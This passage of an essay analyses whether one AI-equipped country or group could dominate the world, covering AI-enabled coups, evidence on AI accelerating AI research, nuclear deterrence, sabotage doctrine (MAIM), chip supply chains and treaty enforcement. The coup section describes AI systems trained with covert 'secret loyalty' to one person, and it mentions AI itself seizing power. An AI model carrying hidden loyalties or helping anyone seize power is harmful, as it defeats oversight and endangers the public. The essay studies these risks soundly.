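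A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks would fall sharply once AI systems replaced human researchers. A data centre full of AIs has no employees for a foreign government to recruit, and its owner could prevent leaks by AIs far more easily than leaks by people across an industry. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a sizeable head start could outgrow everyone if nobody attacks it or imposes a very strong embargo. Those are large exceptions, since a small country that seemed about to dominate the world could expect both. Even if its research stayed secret, rivals could still buy one of its robots and take it apart to learn how it works.

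Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies is the most likely to try, by extending current export controls on AI chips. Such a bloc would contain several independent states, at least at first, so its success would end the rivalry between blocs without immediately ending every state's independence.

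Such a lead might fade once there was nothing left to invent and other countries had caught up, but resources in space could make it permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system while it had 90% of world output could keep its dominant position after losing its technological advantage. Nobody knows how much of space the first country to arrive could keep, so it is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could also take 90% of space.

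The essay also asks whether a company could become dominant. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson first guessed that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI. At that rate the company would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion, which would give its government and competitors time to act. He later added that a burst of progress in AI software might make much faster doubling possible.

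### Power seized from within

Several states could also stay independent while a few people took control of each one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider AI systems better than the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. They identify three dangers:

- **Singular loyalty.** A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him.
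- **Secret loyalty.** Someone who helps to build the systems could train them to serve him in ways that are hard to detect.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have powerful capabilities that nobody else can use or defend against.

*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators now rely on military personnel and civil servants, who can stop a coup if enough of them refuse to take part. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and established democracies are also at risk.

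*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three ways this could happen. Plotters could turn an existing army against its government, a private group could build its own automated force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his power. The third would look the least like a coup because the leader would already hold office.

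History gives this argument a good deal of support. Rulers in both China and Europe made concessions to their subjects in return for soldiers and money, and a ruler whose machines supplied both would have less reason to bargain with anyone. But the historical cases can't show that established rights would disappear once rulers had no reason to bargain, and courts and elections would give people a chance to resist while the machines were still being installed.

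One possible defence against somebody using AI to seize power is to give AI systems some concern for society. MacAskill favours this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, because a wholly obedient AI is like a hammer, which works equally well on a nail and on somebody's head. He thinks the way AI systems behave when somebody tries to seize power is among the most important things for developers to get right. But he also takes seriously the argument that an AI without aims of its own is less likely to seize power itself. Only a few people at each company now decide its AI's character, so this defence depends on some of the people it is meant to guard against.

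A coup in the leading country would also make that country more likely to outgrow the others. Davidson's main doubt is whether a country with competing companies and voters could stop selling its technology abroad. A small group that controlled the government and the economy could forbid the sales. Even if that failed, several states, each run by a small group, would leave little room for trade between people with different values.

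### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

All of this would happen faster if each generation of AI systems improved the next without needing more people or chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires AI's growth rate to rise as AI gets better, even when other inputs stay fixed. Fully automating research wouldn't guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

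Their condition is that three numbers multiplied together exceed 1:

1. The return to research, meaning how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. They put it at about 1, because both seem to have tripled each year.
2. How much one extra unit of AI capability raises research effort.
3. How much better algorithms raise capability, which they put at about 6.5.

The second number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one measure of capability, would have to make research about 15% more productive.

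To see how close actual gains come to 15% a point, Cunningham and colleagues compare two models from the American company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff have since reported working four times as fast with AI, which works out to about 9% a point, though Cunningham and colleagues think the staff exaggerated. At 15% a point, they would have to work roughly ten times as fast.

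They expect each point's effect to be growing, so the average since early 2025 may understate the current effect. The threshold is also uncertain. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing faster than algorithms improve, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

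Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or worked closely with people on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The index was new, and Anthropic used Claude to produce it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records. One Claude model studied how people had done the tasks, and another rated how automated they were. A small improvement can also move many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" at once, so the index could jump without research speeding up nearly as much.

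Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) supports that caution. In an August report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but it did not believe AI had doubled the pace.

Newer evidence suggests that Anthropic's AI development has sped up greatly. METR studied the company's internal data from August to October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives the main estimate: the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's wider range, which allows for more kinds of error, is 1.3 to 3. More computing power did not explain the speedup, and METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research.

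METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to its case, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal on the grounds that the details could help others go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

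In informal polls, some of Anthropic's staff said that the latest model let them work up to twelve times as fast. These were the highest answers, and they can't be compared directly with the tenfold threshold because they concerned a later model and were about people's speed rather than research progress, which also depends on experiments and chips.

A doubled pace could be a one-time increase, which Cunningham and colleagues would call a growth spurt, or the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. METR studied one company, and if American and Chinese developers all doubled their pace, neither country would gain on the other.

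### Chips, factories and people as limits

When part of a process speeds up, the slower parts limit the overall gain. If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 35% faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become Anthropic's bottleneck by June 2026. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that Anthropic's AI agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Better AI might remove these delays by needing less supervision, but OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other limits ease.

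Some improvements in algorithms work only with more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which capability equals *T* times the smaller of *A* and *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 20 adds nothing without more chips.

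Chips have to be made in factories and run in data centres, which need electricity and sites. Local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Further growth in spending on AI may also require more money than the economy can supply, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. AI may advance quickly in software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but much more slowly in work that affects the wider economy. A country could then have the world's best AI researchers while its economy still grew by only 3% a year.

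These limits give other states time to respond, but they may also protect a lead. A rival can steal an algorithm or work it out from a published graph, but it has to build or buy its own chips and power stations. Copying therefore helps a follower less as AI depends more on physical equipment.

Even fairly ordinary growth could be enough if the gap lasted. A power with 30% of world output that grew by 10% a year, against 3% for the rest, would pass half of world output in about 13 years and 90% in about 46. China grew at close to 10% a year for three decades while the rest of the world grew far more slowly. It could do so largely because it was behind and could adopt other countries' technology, and it slowed as it caught up. No country at the technological frontier has sustained such a pace, so the argument that one power could dominate through growth requires AI to make that possible.

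## The case that several AI-equipped powers could stay independent

Even a power that pulled far ahead in wealth would have trouble ruling nuclear-armed rivals. Han could no longer threaten Qin once it had lost its army, but a nuclear state could lose every battle and still destroy the winner's cities.

### Protection for the weaker side

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive a surprise attack and still do unacceptable damage in return. As long as a state has such forces, attacking it is close to suicidal, even if it is weak in other ways. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours that this deterrent would also limit what a country with a large lead in AI could do to its nuclear rivals.

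In their view, disputes between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on which side cares more and will run the greater risk. For example, the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has little leverage over Russia on issues where Russia would threaten to escalate.

In the three-state model, the weakest state had to give up 30 of its 80 units to survive. With a secure nuclear force, it could have refused, even if the other two had attacked together. It also would not have needed an ally, so it could have ignored the kind of bribes and broken promises that Qin used to split its opponents.

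The English Channel protected Britain in a similar way, by keeping stronger armies out. But Britain could also use its safety to rescue weaker states, while a nuclear power that defends an ally risks its own cities. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the rest depend on promises of protection that nobody has fully tested. A country without nuclear weapons could still be divided up by its neighbors, as Poland was, though several independent powers would remain.

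Nuclear threats are also more believable when a state's survival is at stake. A government might well risk nuclear war to prevent an invasion or its own overthrow, but it is much less likely to do so because a rival's economy is growing too fast or the rival's robots have reached an asteroid first. Deterrence therefore protects a state's independence much better than it protects the state's share of the world's resources.

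### Whether AI could find the submarines

Lalwani describes three ways an attacker could escape retaliation: destroy every enemy weapon at once, cut the communications that carry launch orders, or build defences good enough to stop the surviving missiles. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, adds that an attacker might take what it wants in steps too small to justify a nuclear war. Han and Wei lost much of their land to Qin this way, and the method needs no new weapon.

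Submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to destroy. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern designs are so quiet that submarines have collided with one another. AI could help find them by combining faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that scan the surface for wakes. Underwater drones could then follow whatever the sensors found.

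Winter-Levy doubts that this would be enough. The drones have limited endurance, and many sensors would have to be placed in waters where the other side could sabotage them. A defender can jam signals or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

The attacker also has to find all of them. Suppose a rival has eight submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, at least one submarine survives about a third of the time, and it may carry as many as 200 warheads. Even at 99% each, the chance that at least one survives is about 8%. In practice the chances would be linked, because a method that could find one submarine might find them all, but a hidden flaw might also make it miss them all. Lalwani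 asks whether a president would trust an AI system's report of where every Chinese weapon is.

Submarines have been easier to find in the past. From the 1960s to the 1980s the United States was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. It did not attack, which is mildly reassuring, although the Soviet Union had many other weapons that could have survived a first strike.

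Hacking looks no easier. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that American nuclear weapons are not on a network, so nobody can hack them directly, though the systems that transmit launch orders may be more vulnerable. But deterrence can weaken even if nobody attacks. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that reliable detection of submarines could make a state less confident that it could retaliate, which might lead it to keep its missiles ready to launch at shorter notice.

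### The price of a disarming strike

The best argument on the other side is that AI could make disarming a rival affordable. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that this was always physically possible but far too expensive. He thinks that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold for whichever country leads. That country could then afford several huge projects at once, including radar satellites that cover the whole ocean, fleets of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

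He illustrates this with missile defence. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defence loses, because the other side can always add missiles more cheaply. If an interceptor costs only $100,000, the defence wins. But that would take a hundredfold fall in the interceptor's price, and he forecasts a tenfold fall, which would only make an interceptor as expensive as a missile.

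Even a tenfold fall in cost looks ambitious on the figures he gives. At two American rocket companies, research takes 28–48% of spending, and management, sales and legal work take another 21–22%. If AI did all of that work for free, production would still cost 31–51% of the original total, so the $10 million interceptor would cost about $3–5 million. Pimpale can reply that the price of parts also includes a lot of engineering. A star tracker, a sensor that measures which way a satellite is facing, can sell for over $100,000 although its materials may cost only a few thousand. He also expects larger savings on military equipment, because it involves more paperwork and more staff with security clearances.

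However, a rich enough country could afford missile defense even if each interceptor cost more than the missile it was meant to stop. A leader with ten times its rival's military budget could buy a $10 million interceptor for every $1 million missile. A very large lead in output could therefore eventually weaken nuclear deterrence.

The weaker side could build more missiles, sabotage the leader's AI projects or ask for a treaty. Pimpale thinks that the leader would have little reason to sign a treaty, and that sabotage works only if it comes early. The weaker side would have some warning, since nobody can launch thousands of satellites in secret, but it might then be tempted to act while its weapons still worked.

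Submarines probably give nuclear powers decades of protection if AI advances slowly enough for them to respond. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff, in which one country's AI improved too quickly for others to build countermeasures, could change that.

### Sabotage before the lead becomes too large

If a lead is dangerous once it exists, rivals might try to stop anyone from getting one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states will threaten to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. It calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who is now Meta's chief AI officer.

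A state trying to stop a rival's AI project would begin with covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run. It could then move on to open cyberattacks, later to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities. If every government expects this, none has much reason to start a project that its rivals would wreck.

Sabotage would be a kind of balancing, but it would start much earlier than Europe's coalitions did. A state can also do it alone, without waiting for allies who may never come.

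The threat works only if rivals can detect the bid before it succeeds. Hendrycks thinks they could notice, for example, thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people, which he expects would take months to produce a superintelligence. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that automation arrives gradually, so no single step clearly crosses a line. A model trained to write ordinary software will also be better at AI research. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise doubts that governments would recognise the critical threshold in time. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much the company had sped up, and a foreign intelligence service would normally have much less information.

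Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage could persuade a rival to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't threaten to punish what it can't detect, and it needs the inspections to detect it.

A saboteur must also be able to stop the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists past sabotage of nuclear programmes, including the Allies' sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. Germany never built an atomic bomb during the war, but North Korea now has nuclear weapons, and the Stuxnet worm probably hit only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have affected.

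AI may be harder to destroy than centrifuges. Developers can restore a model from a saved copy, and their chips may be spread across many buildings run by different companies. The MIRI essay mentions war games in which the United States and China kept sabotaging each other without stopping either side's progress.

Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that developers could harden their projects enough to escape sabotage. A bunker takes years to build and would still depend on power lines from outside. But better security could make the milder forms of sabotage useless long before anyone finishes a bunker.

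*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if cyberattacks and other sabotage stopped working, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. MIRI also sees pressure to escalate, because a delay is a small penalty compared with the chance of ruling the world. To make the penalty large enough to deter a rival, a state would have to threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

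MAIM also fits awkwardly with nuclear deterrence. A country that bombed a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be attacking a nuclear power's territory, which nuclear weapons are supposed to prevent. The more secure both countries' arsenals are, the less believable the threat of such a strike becomes.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would do nothing while a rival built an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage rivals whether or not anyone approves, and that the useful question is how to keep the situation stable. Their argument is persuasive about motives, but it doesn't show that sabotage would work, and a question raised in the MIRI essay is why we don't see more of it already.

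Other researchers want instead to make governments less afraid of falling behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against whatever a rival's AI produces. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurance as well as resilience. If a state expects to survive even when its rival reaches AGI or superintelligence first, it has less reason to race or attack. But a more resilient industry is also harder to sabotage, so following this advice weakens the deterrent that Hendrycks relies on.

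### Small leads

Both kinds of deterrence are easier to maintain while nobody is far ahead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the company leading its capability index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks.

Most of the companies near the top have been American, though. Competition among them can limit what any one company does, but it is little evidence of whether China or Europe could resist the United States. If a government took control of its leading companies, it would not help anyone abroad that the lead had changed seventeen times among them.

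Open models are better evidence about states. Anyone can download one and run it on their own computers, and many of the strongest come from Chinese companies. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open models were four months behind the best closed ones. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

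The four-month estimate could understate the real gap. Tests cover models that companies have released, and a developer may keep a better one for its own use. Followers also learn from a leader's published models, so they would fall further behind if the leader stopped publishing them.

Four months is a very short lag by Europe's standards. France began mass conscription in 1793, and Prussia adopted it about twenty years later, in 1813–14, but still helped to defeat Napoleon. Prussia could survive such a long lag because French armies had not become unbeatable in the meantime.

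The importance of a lead depends on how much the leader can do before the follower catches up. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that if AI made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would fit into a year. A four-month lead would then equal 40 months of progress at the old pace. If the pace doubled, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests it nearly has, the same lead would equal about eight months.

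The follower would speed up too when it reached the same point four months later, but for a while the leader's systems would be more than three years ahead at the old pace. The leader might use that time to find submarines or secure its own networks. Building factories and satellites would use up much of the lead, because it takes longer than writing software. A small gap today therefore protects well against a slow bid for dominance but poorly against a sudden one.

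A short lead also makes sabotage more useful than the critics suggest. An attack that delays the leader by four months could erase a four-month lead, though it would be almost useless against a ten-year one. A rival that only wants to stay level doesn't have to stop the project for good.

### Chips from several countries

No country makes the most advanced AI chips by itself. Nvidia, an American company, designs many of them, and TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan. TSMC uses machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make, and the mirrors in those machines come from Germany. Most of the fast memory comes from South Korea, and Japan supplies many of the chemicals. In principle, several governments could each cut off supplies to slow down a country that tried to dominate the rest.

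In this respect an AI power today looks more like Napoleon, who depended on his allies, than like Qin, which could take much more of what it needed from its own subjects.

So far, though, the main suppliers have mostly helped to restrict China. The Netherlands and Japan limit sales of chipmaking machines to it, and all of these countries except Taiwan have formal defence alliances with the United States. Their governments might behave differently if an American president seemed about to dominate everyone. But a ban on new chips would work slowly because chips already in data centres would keep running for years.

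China also has leverage over its rivals because it produces most of the world's gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers and weapons factories need. It has suspended a ban on exporting them to the United States, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its own controls, including on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the second-tier H200. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that China has ordered few of them while it tries to build its own supply. He thinks Chinese chips are "probably many years behind".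 He has an interest in saying that the controls work, but if he is roughly right, China is much closer to the US in models than in the chips that run them.

If China succeeds in building a complete chip industry, the system would be more durable in one way, since neither country could cut off the other's chip supply. It would also lose a restraint, because a power that makes its own chips doesn't need its neighbours' consent. Until then both countries depend heavily on Taiwan, about 160 kilometres from the Chinese coast, and a war there could stop the supply for everyone.

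Limits on chips may also work better than limits on AI research. MIRI suggests that deterrence should start with advanced chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, which foreign governments can watch more easily than a model's abilities. Such limits would also slow progress on useful AI.

### What the American and Chinese governments have agreed

Threats are less likely to escalate if governments can explain accidents to each other. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced talks, which the American side calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and planned a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. The dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

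Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for such a channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into a computer system in either country. Notification could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack and retaliating with sabotage.

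Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before the next summit, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to test advanced models and keep human judgement in control. Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip restrictions. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed a human must be involved in any major military action that uses AI.

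The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or be verified. Chinese state media support part of Bessent's account. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must always remain under human control, but that is much broader than a rule about military decisions.

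Even a written rule would need to define human involvement more clearly, because an officer who approves every AI recommendation within two seconds is technically involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever AI recommends. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing.

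The 1713 settlement over the Spanish throne was much firmer than the understanding in Shenzhen, because several powers had signed it and shown they would fight over it. The Shenzhen understanding is between two countries, so no third party has promised to act if either breaks it.

Its survival also depends on the rest of the relationship. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and the two presidents are expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump told Xi they would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, but Trump has only two years left in office.

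## How long several powers must last for bargains to hold

A bargain over distant galaxies would have to last far longer than the understanding in Shenzhen. How long several powers must coexist to support it depends on whether it would still bind them after one became much stronger.

If an agreement binds whoever holds power later, several powers need to last only until they have made it. One could then outgrow the rest, and the others would still get what it had promised. If nothing binds the stronger party, the others must stay strong enough to resist it for as long as it owes them anything, which could be forever if it promised to leave a galaxy alone.

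At the rough premodern survival rate of 70% to 90% per century, a system of states has a 96–99% chance of lasting another ten years, but a 3–35% chance of lasting another thousand. So a system that will probably last long enough for states to sign an agreement may have little chance of lasting as long as the agreement needs to be enforced.

### Why a stronger partner breaks its promises

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, compares rival states to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Neither can rely on the other's promise to leave him alone. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep a bargain going by punishing whoever cheats, but that doesn't work here because the betrayal kills the person who would punish it.

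Fearon assumes that the states know each other's strength and motives perfectly. They may still fight, because neither can commit to keeping a bargain. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that the same problem arises when power shifts quickly from one state to another.

Suppose two states share something that yields 1 unit a year for eleven years. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning everything, and each loses 0.5 units to the war whoever wins. Fighting is therefore worth 11/2 − 0.5 = 5.0 to each. A binding even split would be worth 5.5 to each.

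Now suppose that one state is declining, and its chance of winning will fall to 20% if it waits a year. Ten units will then remain, and the rising state could expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 = 7.5 from a war, so it will leave its rival at most 2.5. Even if the declining state also takes all of the first year's unit, it gets at most 3.5 by waiting. If the rising state bargains hard, it will offer only the 1.5 that its rival could then expect from war, and waiting will be worth only 2.5. In either case, the declining state can expect more from attacking now.

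This is a preventive war, in which a state fights because it expects to be weaker later. The rising state would gladly promise an even split and might mean it, but its rival has to consider what the rising state, or its next government, will do once it can take more.

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls to the same 20%, but over three years, by ten percentage points a year. The declining state could take all three units from those years and 2.1 of the remaining eight, for a total of 5.1, which is slightly better than fighting. The rising state would never gain by breaking the deal. There is time for concessions like these when a country overtakes its rivals over several decades, but there may not be when it does so within a year.

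The cost of war matters too. In Powell's version, the benefits continue forever and both states are patient. If war destroys a share *d* of everything at stake, the declining state attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than

*d* / (1 − *d*).

If war destroys a tenth, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys a third, the fall has to exceed 50 points, and if it destroys half or more, no fall is large enough. Nuclear weapons should therefore make preventive war between great powers rare, even when power is shifting quickly. They do much less to discourage attacks that destroy little, such as sabotaging a rival's data centres.

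*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state builds superintelligence. The shift in power could be large enough to motivate such a war, but an attacker would have as much trouble as a saboteur detecting the project and stopping it.

Monteiro and Debs (2018) argue in *An Economic Theory of War* that a weaker state may have a reason to fight even while it is rising, if a dominant economy can't promise not to exploit its position and so discourages the weaker state from investing. Powell adds that peace can be expensive, because states have to keep paying for the forces that deter an attack. A state may prefer one war to paying for those forces indefinitely, which weakens the case that a balance of power could last for thousands of years.

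Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard account doesn't explain how fighting solves the problem. In the example above, fighting solves it only because the winner takes everything. Real wars often leave the loser able to fight again. Germany lost in 1918 and was strong enough to start another war in 1939.

### What an unbreakable contract would need

MacAskill gives the argument for iron-clad contracts in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), drawing on earlier work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman.

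MacAskill begins with a single government that wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. It builds every military and police machine to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making machines that don't. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack can destroy it. From time to time, it reloads the original copy to check whether later versions have drifted from their purpose. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means.

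Two countries could do the same with a treaty if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty. MacAskill thinks this would be possible, at least in principle, if researchers learned to read an AI's aims from its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

The hardest part is making the treaty cover every machine, state and situation. Inspectors could examine every machine a government showed them and still miss a secret factory. A treaty also binds only the states that sign it, so two careful partners could still lose everything to a third power, as the Greek kingdoms did to Rome. The AGI would also need to interpret the treaty in situations its makers never foresaw, and it might surprise them even while staying faithful to their words.

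Fin Moorhouse examines enforcement in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). States usually keep agreements partly because they fear sanctions and a bad reputation, but neither would matter much to a state that could dominate everyone by breaking its word. He considers several other ways to hold such a state to an agreement.

| Arrangement | How it would work | Main weakness |
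|---|---|---|
| Balanced growth | Each side retaliates if the other grows too fast | One side may secretly build something decisive |
| Fixed terms | The parties renegotiate every 20 years or so | Each races for a stronger position before the next round |
| Self-binding | Each side installs AI systems that would damage it if it cheated | The other side may be unable to tell what those systems would really do |
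| Joint enforcer | The parties build an AI-controlled force strong enough to deter both | Someone might capture it |

Arms control offers partial precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's nuclear arsenals with satellites and, later, inspections. In a 1972 treaty they also limited missile defences, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other and had less to gain by cheating. The United States withdrew in 2002, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia was much weaker, giving notice as the treaty allowed. A bargain between values would need to survive this kind of shift in power.

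Moorhouse is "fairly unsure" whether such a deal is possible, though more hopeful than not. That view seems reasonable for the joint enforcer and the self-binding systems, because nobody has tried either. Balanced growth seems less promising because it relies on retaliation, which stops working once one side can eliminate the other.

### Signing early and enforcing late

Moorhouse also explains why the parties would have to sign early. Suppose two powers have 10 units of resources each and an even chance of dominating the world. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser 1. If they shared instead, each would get 5,000.

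He assumes that governments value every tenfold increase in what they control equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then only as good as a guaranteed 100 units, far worse than the 5,000 each power would get from an even split. Both powers would still accept an even split if one of them had a 90% chance of winning. Above about 92%, the likely winner would refuse, though it might still agree to a split that gave it more and its rival less.

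The result depends heavily on that assumption. A government that valued every unit equally would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units, so it would have no reason to share. A government is more likely to think this way if it has a cause that can always use more resources, as the utilitarians who want the distant galaxies do.

The powers probably couldn't enforce a deal until long after the best time to sign it. Determining an AI's aims reliably may take research that only advanced AI can do, and by then one side may be well ahead. Between signing and enforcement, the parties would have to rely on ordinary deterrence. So even if unbreakable contracts are possible, several powers have to last until they can put such contracts in place, which could be years after they agree on terms.

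A series of short agreements might cover this period. MacAskill describes how a government that is secure for ten years can use that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, and then for forty, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A treaty could work the same way if the parties used each term to improve their inspections. For example, if the risk of collapse is 10% in the first term and halves in each term after that, the treaty has about an 81% chance of never collapsing. If the risk stays at 10% a term, more than half of such treaties will have collapsed within seven terms.

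Space might also make contracts less necessary. Forethought notes that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, every group could keep whatever it was first given, and a balance of power could last indefinitely. A group that had received its galaxies would then need no further help from its partners. But it would still need a contract if the others had promised to use their own galaxies in a certain way, such as without cruelty to animals.

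### How Poland disappeared from a system that survived

In the 1760s Poland was one of the largest countries in Europe, but it was badly governed and weaker than its neighbours. Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and its gains alarmed Austria. Frederick the Great of Prussia pushed for all three powers to take Polish land, so that none of them gained too much on the others. In 1772 they took about 30% of the country, which kept the balance among the great powers.

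The Poles signed an alliance with Prussia in 1790 and adopted a constitution in 1791 that would have strengthened their government. Russia invaded the next year, partly to stop this reform. Prussia refused to help its ally, and in 1793 it joined Russia in taking more of the country. In 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what was left, and Poland did not become fully independent again until 1918.

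Poland was in the position of the rising state in Powell's model. It couldn't convince Russia that a stronger Poland would be harmless, and its neighbours were strong enough to act before the reforms took effect.

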